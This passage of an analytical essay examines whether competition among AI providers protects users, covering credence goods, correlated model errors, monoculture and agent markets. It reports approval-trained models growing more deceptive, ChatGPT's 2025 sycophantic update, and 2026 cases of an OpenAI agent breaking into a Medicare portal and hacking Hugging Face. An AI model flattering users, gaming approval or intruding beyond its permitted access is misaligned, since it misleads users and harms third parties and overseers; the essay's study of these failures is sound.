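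Shared biases could also come from how companies train their models. *Utility Engineering* (2025) finds that the preferences of language models become more alike as the models get larger, even across model families, and suggests that similar training data may be the cause. This convergence is good for users if the models are moving toward what users want, but otherwise the market is losing the diversity that the theorem requires.

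Collina and colleagues also consider providers that all try to match the user but miss at random, so their errors tend to cancel. Their formula for how many providers this takes gives 415 for ten possible actions, ten states, an ε of 0.1 and a 5 percent chance of failure. That estimate is cautious, and fewer could be enough with well-chosen weights, but only a handful of companies train leading models. The errors also have to be independent, because adding providers does not average out a mistake that they all make.

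They respond that the condition gets easier to satisfy as more differently biased models become available, which is true if the new models really are different. They leave open how anyone could check whether a particular market meets the condition, and which regulations or incentives would encourage providers to meet it.

### Users who can't judge or can't leave

In the doctor example, Provider B gains from honesty only because the doctor notices and acts on it. If she can't tell good advice from bad, she keeps prescribing A and Provider B stays at 2 points. Competition may even reward deception, as El (2025) warns in *Moloch's Bargain*. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the user draws correct conclusions from what she hears and uses the models optimally, and they list weakening these assumptions as a priority for future work. The providers also need unusual abilities. Yachbes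 and Tardos point to earlier work showing that, with several advisers, calculating even one adviser's best response is computationally intractable in general.

Users can sometimes make the task easier by first asking for a neutral comparison table. When Maier and colleagues had users do this, sponsored flight recommendations fell from 46.9 to 1.0 percent in the open-weight models and to zero in the two OpenAI models. A table works for flights because travellers can see that one flight costs twice as much as another. Maier and colleagues don't expect user education or price-comparison sites to solve the payday loan problem.

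Their experiment also raises a doubt about the assumption that providers commit in advance. Collina and colleagues justify this assumption by the time and money that training takes, and they accept that it may fit less well as AI systems become more changeable. But the bias towards sponsored flights came from a few lines of text, which the company running the assistant could rewrite in minutes. So a doctor who tests a model in March may be using it under different instructions in April.

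The paper doesn't include switching costs, which would weaken its guarantee. Suppose that the doctor already uses Provider A and that moving to another provider would be as bad for her as losing 1.5 points per patient, perhaps because her records are in Provider A's system. A perfectly honest rival offers her 7 points, so Provider A can keep her by offering 5.5. It can do this by recommending the right drug to everyone who needs drug A but only a quarter of those who need drug B, while the other three-quarters get the wrong drug. In general, the user can lose up to 2ε or the switching cost, whichever is larger.

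The theorems also assume that providers compete, but pricing algorithms can learn to collude, and a few companies may end up with most of the market.

### Users who want different things

Alice has a single set of preferences, but a real provider serves millions of people who disagree. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to many users and finds that the outcome depends heavily on whether providers can treat users differently.

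For example, two traders might both consult the same two providers. Provider 1 gains 1 point if Trader 1 reads the market correctly and 2 points if Trader 2 stays out of it. Provider 2's payoffs are the same with the traders swapped. If each provider has to give both traders the same advice, neither will say anything useful, because silence keeps both traders out of the market and gives each provider 2 points, while the truth would bring both traders in and give each provider only 1. If the providers can personalise their advice, Provider 1 will inform Trader 1 and Provider 2 will inform Trader 2. Both traders end up well informed, although each provider would have gained more if both had stayed silent.

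This matters for the dispute over open weights because the sequel by Collina and colleagues treats an open-weight model as the standard example of a model that can't tell its users apart. Publishing weights lets more people hold a model but may weaken this protection for its users. Competition can still protect them under a stricter condition, roughly that each provider's aims are a mix of its users' aims. In tests on OpinionQA, the models' errors in fitting this condition were 30 to 40 percent larger than for the weaker one, though adding a second or third provider made it much easier to cover every group. The analysis leaves out one advantage of open weights, that users can retrain a model whose bias they dislike.

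Both papers measure success only by what users want. A patient with a mild infection may ask for antibiotics that will help him a little and make the drugs less effective for everyone else. A model perfectly aligned with him would recommend the antibiotics, so a market that matches this model does not protect the people who later catch a resistant infection.

Competition between providers can harm other people when the user is a fraudster who wants help writing scam letters. As long as every provider is unwilling to help, no mix of their aims comes close to his, and he has no guarantee of good service. Their shared bias against him protects everyone else. But the convex hull condition allows all the weight to go to one provider, so a single company that is willing to help him can satisfy it.

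## Feedback and whether users can learn from it

The theorems about competition assume that the doctor draws correct conclusions from the output of the drug companies' models. In practice she has to learn from results. Before she next chooses a drug or a model, she has to see what happened to the patient, judge whether the outcome was good, and work out whether the AI's advice affected it.

Any of these steps can fail. A patient who gets worse may go to another clinic, so the doctor never hears about it. A patient who gets better might have recovered without the pill, in which case the doctor credits the model with a cure it didn't cause. Or the result may be clear but arrive a month after the doctor has renewed her contract with the model's provider.

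### Before purchase, after use, or never

Economists sort goods by when the buyer can judge them. In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated search goods, which people can judge before they buy, from experience goods, which they can judge only by using them. Three years later Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality the buyer can't judge at reasonable cost even after using them. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix, after which the patient feels the same whether or not the organ was diseased. The roofing company's customers are in the same position, because an owner who replaces a sound roof never finds out that the old one would have lasted.

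People use AI for search, experience and credence goods. A birthday poem is a search good, since the user can read it before she puts it in the card. A script that renames 400 photographs is an experience good, because she finds out whether it worked by running it and checking the names. For most people, a translation into a language they can't read is a credence good, and so is a contract clause that will matter only if the business partners have a dispute.

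The class depends on the user as well as the task. A summary of a report is a search good for someone who has read the report, but people usually want a summary so that they don't have to read the report, and for them it is a credence good. A piece of work can also belong to two classes. A shopkeeper who has AI build her website can see whether the checkout works, but not whether the site leaks card numbers.

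The market argument looks good for the first two classes, which probably cover a lot of everyday use. It may still work for the third, since people manage to buy car repairs and surgery. They get second opinions, read reviews by people who know more than they do, and rely on licences. A few expert customers can also protect everyone else if the seller has to offer everyone the same product. This protection weakens if a provider can tell its users apart, because it can then give careful answers only to the people who check. Personalised advice helped the two traders who consulted the same providers, but it could hurt users who rely on others to check.

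### Training a model to win approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and James Zou examined what a model learns from customers who choose before they can check its claims. They used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote competing versions of sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini with different life stories, then commented on the versions and each picked one.

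El and Zou trained the models in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains a model on the version that most of the audience preferred and discards the rest. Text feedback does the same but also trains the model to predict the audience's comments. The trained models then competed against their untrained versions on new material. GPT-4o checked for false or harmful content, and El and Zou agreed with 88 of the 100 verdicts they reviewed by hand.

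The paper's abstract combines figures from different runs. It sets a 6.3 percent gain in sales beside a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing. The gain comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, which raised deceptive pitches by only 5.7 percent, and the 14 percent comes from Llama after text feedback. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. These are the matched results for text feedback:

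| Task and model | Contests won against untrained version | Fault | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
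| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Some of these changes are small. Llama, for example, wrote about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The largest change is in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation went from about one post in 60 to one in 21, despite instructions to stay truthful. El and Zou also found that both models used more populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often in the posts.

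Llama's social media posts are the exception, because they became more accurate while winning more readers. Llama started with far more disinformation than Qwen, but after training the two models were fairly close, at 5.53 and 4.79 percent. Perhaps training on approval moves a model towards the level of inaccuracy its audience tolerates, whether it starts above or below that level, though two models are too few to tell.

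The results also depend on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people who had only an age, sex, education, income and type of neighbourhood. The trained models won just as convincingly, and on average misrepresentation still rose by 18 percent and populism by 19 percent. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. So the experiment doesn't show that competing for approval always makes a model less honest. It also doesn't show that the false claims won people over, since Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but sold hardly any better.

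When El and Zou showed real people pairs of Llama's product descriptions, the participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent, almost exactly what the simulation predicted. This test covered only sales. Participants were asked which description would make people more likely to buy, and none of them received a product and found out whether its description was true.

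That omission matters more for some false claims than for others. In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone", though the product information did not mention silicone. Someone who buys the case can feel what it's made of and send it back. In another, the trained model wrote that a bombing in Quetta had killed 80 people, when the news article gave at least 78. Few readers will discover that mistake. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know enough to punish invented claims, and buyers would also punish some of the sales pitches with returns and bad reviews. For the posts and campaign statements, the only feedback may be the reader's first impression.

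### The flattering update to ChatGPT

In April 2025 OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. An update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes how the model uncritically praised almost any idea, including harmful ones. The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

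OpenAI's later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), traces the fault partly to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI had added these ratings as a new reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to increase. The ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the ratings and several other changes, each of which had looked like an improvement, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

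OpenAI then tested the update on a small number of users, who liked it. Its automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. It spent the next two days watching early use and internal signals, including feedback from users, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI doesn't specify in its account which signal convinced it, but by then users, AI experts and former executives were complaining about the flattery.

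So user feedback helped cause the fault and later helped expose it. The difference seems to be what people were judging. Someone who clicks a thumbs-up has just read one answer about her own idea, and has no reason to suspect that the model praises everyone else's ideas too. The testers had used the model for a long time and were judging whether it behaved as it should. People who complained after the release could also compare what it had told different users.

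This quick correction counts in favour of learning from use, but it differed somewhat from the one the market argument predicts. OpenAI doesn't mention customers leaving for a rival in its account, and the small group whose reactions most resembled a market test had preferred the flattering version. The correction also depended on one company being able to replace the model for everybody at once. If OpenAI had published the weights of the flattering version, anyone who enjoyed it could have kept it.

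### What delay costs

Suppose a new AI service has a million users, use doubles every three months, and the service has a fault that nobody has noticed. After a year, the fault affects 16 million people. If each person's month of use counts as one user-month, the fault has by then affected about 65 million user-months. If somebody had noticed it after three months, the total would have been about 4.3 million. Noticing the fault in a quarter of the time therefore cuts exposure to a fifteenth, whereas it would cut exposure only to a quarter if use stayed level.

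Growth also helps to reveal rare faults. If something goes wrong once in a million conversations, a service with a thousand conversations a day will take almost three years, on average, to produce its first case, while a service with a million a day will average one case daily. But somebody still has to recognise the fault, and with a credence good, whose quality users can't judge even after using it, cases can accumulate for years before anyone does.

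Frequent updates also make it harder for users to learn from feedback. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. A user who discovers that year-old advice was bad has learned something about a model that may no longer exist. She can still learn whether to trust the company, but she has to guess whether it has fixed the fault.

Two cases from 2026 illustrate how long it can take even to notice that an AI agent has done something wrong. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the first from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, an internal version of an OpenAI agent, without the usual safeguards, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance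 scheme, and retrieved non-public files.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of the company's evaluation and training runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an inbox for tips from the public. The agency's staff first saw the email the following afternoon, 84 days after the incident. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI knew about the incident, and another 29 passed before it emailed the agency.

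The damage was small. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent had reached aggregated statistics but no individual's medical data. He called the delay in reporting the breach utterly unacceptable. Nothing in the portal had alerted the agency to the breach, so the agency couldn't start fixing the weakness until the company responsible told it.

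In the break-in at Hugging Face that summer, the victim noticed before OpenAI did. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI's agent had been hacking for days and that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted. A small business with nobody to read its attack logs, such as a dentist's office, might not have found out until someone emailed it.

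Both agents belonged to a single large provider, so these cases are not failures of decentralised use, but they suggest how hard the problem could be for smaller operators. OpenAI found the Medicare incident because it had kept records of its runs and had a security team to search them. A firm with ten employees that runs an agent on an open-weight model may have neither. Such a firm will run far fewer agents than OpenAI, but there may be many firms like it.

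### Adding feedback on purpose

In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne. Patients answer a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone, and the service starts at $4.99 a month. A patient can see whether her skin clears up, but she can't easily tell whether another cream would have been better or safer, so part of what she buys is a credence good. As ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports, the company has arranged for physicians to judge that part, in three stages:

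1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient gets it.
2. Up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month, plus every case that involves a side effect or that the AI has passed to a human.

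The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, Nolla needs 95 percent agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The design supplies most of what an ordinary customer lacks, because a qualified person who knows that the AI made the decision sees and judges it before many more people depend on the AI.

The first 500 patients are too few to rule out rare harm. If the treatment seriously hurt one patient in a thousand, the chance of seeing no such case among them would still be about 61 percent. Agreement with physicians also measures judgment rather than patients' health. Acne treatments commonly take a couple of months to work, so the first stage could end before anyone knows how the first patients did. These limits seem acceptable for acne cream because an early mistake is unlikely to be irreversible.

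An earlier Utah pilot illustrates how expert review can catch what customers would miss. In the pilot, the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions for 191 common drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports on the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28 percent, and the physicians considered 31 percent of those escalations too cautious.

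Out of every 100 requests, then, the physicians wanted more information about six or seven renewals and thought about nine patients had been held up needlessly. Those nine know they didn't get their pills and may well complain. A second physician looked at the six or seven and usually thought renewal was appropriate after all, though in about two cases neither physician did. Without any review, those six or seven patients would have got what they asked for and had little reason to complain. If Doctronic learned only from its customers' complaints, it would have a reason to approve more renewals and hardly any reason to approve fewer. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle calls repeat use "off the charts", which shows that patients like the service but not whether the renewals were right. The physicians' figures have weaknesses too, because the reviewers were Doctronic's own and the sample was small.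 Utah has started an independent review. The state's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had begun, and in April it asked for the pilot to be suspended immediately.

Expert review also costs money. Having two physicians read every case must cost far more than the $4.99 a month a patient pays, and a rival that skipped the review could charge less. Patients would have trouble using their own results to tell the two services apart. Nolla proposed its own safety protocol, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires it to follow that protocol for the twelve-month pilot and to get the state's written consent before changing it. The agreement also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for medical harm, so an injured patient can still sue. A lawsuit is feedback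 too, though it may come long after hundreds of patients have been treated.

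## Independent judgment and shared errors

Nolla's two physicians will catch more errors than one would only if they make different mistakes. If both learned the same outdated rule in medical school, the second will approve the errors the first makes by following it. The market argument depends on the same condition on a larger scale. A user who can't judge an AI's answer herself may still rely on reviews, votes or prices that combine many people's judgments. Combining judgments works best when one person's errors don't predict another's.

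The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic version of this idea in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers and voters, independently of each other, all have the same better-than-even chance of being right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) shows that the chance that the majority is right then rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the majority of 11 voters is right about 75 percent of the time, and the majority of 101 voters about 98 percent. But on a misleading question, where each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority of 101 voters is right about 2 percent of the time.

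Voters can lose their independence without talking to each other. A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but jurors who heard the same lying witness will still tend to make the same mistake. Consulting the same AI model in private can have the same effect.

### What a million judgments are worth

Suppose n people each estimate the value of a house, and somebody averages their estimates. Each person's error has variance σ², which is its average squared size if people are as likely to guess too high as too low. Any two people's errors have correlation r, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The variance of the average is then σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. With independent errors it would be σ²/n, so the n people do only as well as a smaller number of independent ones:

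effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If r is 0.2, ten people are worth 3.6 independent ones, and a million people are worth about 5. The effective number never exceeds 1/r, however many people join. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called such upper bounds "remarkably low". The formula describes the precision of an average and doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote.

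Independence also matters only where something combines the judgments. Suppose a million people ask whether two drugs are safe together, each answer has a 5 percent chance of being wrong, and everyone acts alone. If the errors are independent, about 50,000 people get bad advice, and most of them know somebody who got good advice. If everyone gets the same answer, there is a 95 percent chance that nobody gets bad advice and a 5 percent chance that all million do. The expected number of mistakes is the same in both cases, but in the second, nobody has a different answer that would let them point out the mistake.

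*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gives values of r for when many users consult few models. It tested small models on Fermi estimates, rough calculations of quantities that are hard to look up. Errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906, so 30 answers from one model were equivalent to 1.10 independent ones. The correlation between answers from different models was 0.591.

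Suppose a million users divide evenly among three such models and accept whatever answers they get. Two random users share a model a third of the time, so the average correlation is 0.906 × ⅓ + 0.591 × ⅔, or about 0.70. Their million answers are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judgments. Even if each user had a different model, the answers would be equivalent to only about 1.7.

### Better for each firm, worse for both

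Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The usual worry is that they will all fail together when conditions change. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that monoculture can also do harm in ordinary conditions, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what it replaces.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own recruiters' ranking of the candidates or a more accurate ranking from a tool that both firms can buy. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

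Suppose, for example, that there are three candidates, one excellent and two equally mediocre. A firm's own recruiters rank the excellent candidate first 60 percent of the time, second 20 percent and last 20 percent. The tool ranks her first 70 percent of the time, second 15 percent and last 15 percent. A firm's chance of hiring her depends on what both firms use:

| | Rival uses its own recruiters | Rival uses the tool |
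|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiters | 44% | 40.5% |
| Firm uses the tool | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm is better off with the tool whatever its rival does, so both buy it. Each then has a 42.5 percent chance of hiring the excellent candidate, compared with 44 percent if neither had bought it.

With a shared ranking, nobody hires the candidate if the tool ranks her last, which happens 15 percent of the time. With separate recruiters, the firm that hires first passes her over 40 percent of the time, but the other firm's recruiters then make their own assessment and pick her in 70 percent of those cases. So she goes unhired only 12 percent of the time.

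The trap exists only if the tool is better, but not much better; in this example, that means ranking her first between about 67 and 76 percent of the time. If the tool were less accurate than that, a firm whose rival already had it would have no reason to adopt it too, and if it were more accurate, both firms would gain.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's general proof needs two conditions. When two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must on average be better than its second. The firm that hires second must also do better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate. Under these conditions, however skilled the recruiters are, there is a more accurate tool that leaves both firms worse off when they share it. Several standard models of ranking errors meet the conditions, but in another, the Plackett–Luce model, sharing a ranking does no harm.

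The losses in their worked examples are small. Total hire quality falls by about 4 percent in one case with two firms, and in another with three, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. But they can also construct cases where a positive total turns negative. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

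In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés and 20 language models. Of the markets where firms used AI, the one where every firm used the same model was the worst at hiring the best applicants. But accuracy mattered more than diversity. Firms did best when each used a recent model from one of five companies, even though these models' errors were more alike than those of models picked at random.

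Applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better when all firms shared a model, because the applicants it ranked highest could choose among several offers. Shared judgment left other applicants worse off. When 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3 percent if the firms' rankings had been unrelated. Some of that 20 percent may have been unsuited to the job.

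### How alike the models' mistakes are

Kim and colleagues also examined two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them.

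Flawed test questions explain some of this agreement. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined questions on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer and found that some of the questions were flawed. But such flaws are unlikely to explain most of the agreement. In the Fermi experiment, an audit flagged only 5.5 percent of the answer key as possibly wrong, and removing those items hardly changed the shared error.

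Three experiments from 2026 measured the correlation directly:

- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people.
- Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses to a prompt. They compared five small open-weight models with three leading ones, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.
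- Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known.

| Task | Models | Correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing sentences | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Choosing responses, small models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 |
| Choosing responses, leading models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
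| Forecasting | 3 | 0.77 | 1.2 |

Kohli's nine models reached 72.0 percent accuracy by majority vote, while the best single model scored 71.8 percent. Independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. People aren't fully independent either. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. Spiro cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, at which even a huge crowd would be equivalent to at most 3 to 10 independent forecasters.

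A second opinion from another company's model helps less than one might expect. In Hossain and colleagues' test, errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different providers and at 0.40 between Google's own models. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found a larger difference, with correlations of 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 within a family and 0.47 across families. On a mathematics competition, panels of two to four different models beat the same number of answers from one model by 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points. Asking a different model is therefore worthwhile, but its errors are far from independent of the first model's.

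Models' errors may also be most correlated on new questions, where nobody can look up the answer. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) compared six models' forecasts and found that the correlation between their squared errors was 0.42 for events before the models' training data ended and 0.62 for later events. The increase was largest among the four Claude models.

A group can disagree and still settle on the wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions in a test of Colombian law. But the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, and a majority vote scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. Consulting all 15 would help a lot if the user could recognise the right answer, but relying on the best model would work better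 than counting votes.

### The same ideas

A market also needs people to try different things. If a thousand small businesses ask AI for a slogan and all get the same one, none of them got a wrong answer, but their customers have less to choose from.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, collecting 50 responses to each request from each model. They scored pairs of responses for similarity in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. In 79 percent of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced exactly the same motto when asked to write one for a social media page about success and wealth.

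Jiang and colleagues used randomly paired responses as a baseline, with similarity scores of 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these pairs mostly answer different requests. They found that responses to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas. Some of the effect remains under this fairer comparison, since the original study's same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

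They also point out that nobody collected human answers to the same requests. In the best-known example, models asked for a metaphor about time mostly compare it to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues found this comparison in 80.5 percent of responses from 15 newer models. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and responses about time were among the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer and colleagues tried. So the models repeat themselves, but it is unclear whether they do so more than people would.

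### When shared errors do less harm

Defenders of decentralised use can reply that users of the same model don't all ask it the same thing. If one person asks about a rash and another about a lease, a mistake in one answer is usually weak evidence of a mistake in the other, so r may be close to zero. This reply works for isolated errors, but not for a fault that affects answers of every kind, like the flattery in ChatGPT's 2025 update, or when many people face the same question at once, as in an election or a bank run.

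Users also know things that the model doesn't. Suppose each user averages the model's estimate with her own, both are equally accurate, and the users' own errors are independent of each other and of the model's. If she gives the model a weight of w, her error correlates with another user's at w² / (w² + (1 − w)²):

| Weight on the model | Correlation between users | Most that a crowd can be worth |
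|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.1 | 10 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 75% | 0.9 | 1.1 |

Each user individually does best by giving the model's answer a weight of 50 percent, which halves her expected squared error. But if a large crowd does this, averaging their answers still leaves a quarter of the original squared error, whereas it would have removed nearly all of it if they had ignored the model. As in the hiring case, private knowledge therefore protects the crowd only if people rely on it more than is good for them individually.

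Some evidence suggests that skilled people keep their own views. Spiro looked at 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but their movement towards the true outcome explained this shift. However, the test had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an influence as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also more accurate than the models Spiro tested, so they had little reason to defer to the models.

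Customising a model helps to the extent that it lowers r. Changing the instructions seems to do little to reduce shared errors. When Kohli reworded the prompt or made the models' answers more random, the nine models were still equivalent to about 2.2 independent models, and asking them to reason step by step reduced this to 1.9. Rewording works better for varying ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, their metaphors became substantially more varied on several measures, though the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly increase. Training a model on a hospital's own patient records might lower r more than rewording does. If customisation halved r among Kohli's nine models, they would be equivalent to 3.5 independent models.

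The most persuasive reply is that an accurate shared tool can beat a diverse crowd. If everyone adopts one tool, the group's squared error equals the tool's. A large crowd's squared error is about r times that of one member. With r at 0.2, the tool does better if its squared error is less than a fifth of a typical person's, which means its typical error must be less than about 45 percent of that person's.

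In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the three leading models were worth only 1.4 independent judges, but their majority was right 93.3 percent of the time. The five small models were worth 2.8, but their majority was right 70.5 percent of the time. A panel combining the small models with six leading ones was worth 3.8 independent judges and was right 91.5 percent of the time, slightly less than the three alone. On a second dataset, where the leading models were not much more accurate than the small ones, the mixed panel was right 71.3 percent of the time and the three leading models 68.0 percent, a difference of only about ten answers out of 300.

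## When AI agents choose for their users

Smith's merchant chose his own cargo, and the doctor who consulted two drug companies' models still wrote the prescription herself. An AI agent can make the choice for its user. She says what she wants, and the agent searches, bargains and pays. This saves her time, and the agent may search more widely than she would have had the patience to. But Smith and Hayek relied on what people know about their own situations, and the user now has to convey that knowledge to the agent in a few sentences of instructions.

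Researchers have started to test such markets by building small artificial ones and filling them with AI agents. The agents have mostly done well in markets designed to solve an assigned problem. Results are more mixed when agents trade on behalf of people who want different things.

### Markets that solve a set task

In *Economy of Minds* (2026), Qi, Su and colleagues at Harvard built a market of agents that are each too limited to do a whole task well. For example, one agent is allowed only to write plans, and another can use only one search tool. At each step, the agents whose instructions fit the situation enter an auction. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted just before it. The agent that completes the task collects a reward.

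Suppose a planner bids $2, an executor $3 and a verifier $4, and a correct answer earns $10. The planner pays $2 to the house and gets $3 from the executor, so it gains $1. The executor also gains $1, and the verifier gains $6. If the plan is useless and no other agent bids to continue from it, the planner loses its $2. Agents can therefore earn money for a useful early step, even though only the last step earns a reward.

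Agents also pay rent. The system deletes those that run out of money, replaces them with corrected versions, and copies the richest ones with small changes. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) describes small societies of 10 to 17 agents. All the agents in a society ran on the same language model and differed only in their instructions and bids.

| Task | Comparison system | Market, average | Market, best run |
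|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics | 51.9% | 43.9% | 57.0% |
| Questions about company filings | 45.0% | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Open-ended science questions | 1.8% | 8.5% | 20.0% |
| Cost of moving data between computers (lower is better) | 930 | 673 | 657 |

On a fifth task, chip design, the market also did slightly better than a single agent with full access to the task. In mathematics, the market's average run did worse than the single agent. Qi and colleagues emphasise the market's best run, which scored 57.0 percent and beat the single agent.

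It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from prices. On the questions about company filings, removing the auction lowered the average score from 52.5 to 48.0 percent, while removing the step that replaces failed agents with new variants lowered it to 26.0 percent. The bids also carry little information, because the system sets each agent's bid once, just above the highest competing bid, so that every newcomer gets at least one chance to act. The experiment therefore seems to be better evidence for the value of replacing failed agents than for Hayek's idea that prices communicate information.

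In Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek*, Rohit Krishnan tested three ways of having AI models do 15 tasks he wrote, five each in coding, reasoning and synthesis. A strong model working alone averaged 7.2 out of 10 and cost $1.69 in total. When a strong model acted as manager, splitting the work among three others, checking their answers and revising the result, the average fell to 6.7 and the cost rose to $5.33. A market in which three models bid for each task also averaged 7.2 and cost $1.34, about a quarter as much as the manager.

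The market's advantage was in reasoning, where it scored 7.1 and the other two arrangements scored just over 5. The single model did best on coding, which Krishnan attributes to the need to keep a whole program in view at once. He had found in earlier work that models are bad at predicting whether they can do a task, so their bids were poor guides to which model should do it. The market benefited from having a judge check each answer and letting another model try after a failure. A single model might also have done better with a judge and a second attempt. The test's 15 tasks are too few to settle much.

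*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) reports another favourable case, a simulated research market in which the agents and the platform that ran the auctions all made a profit.

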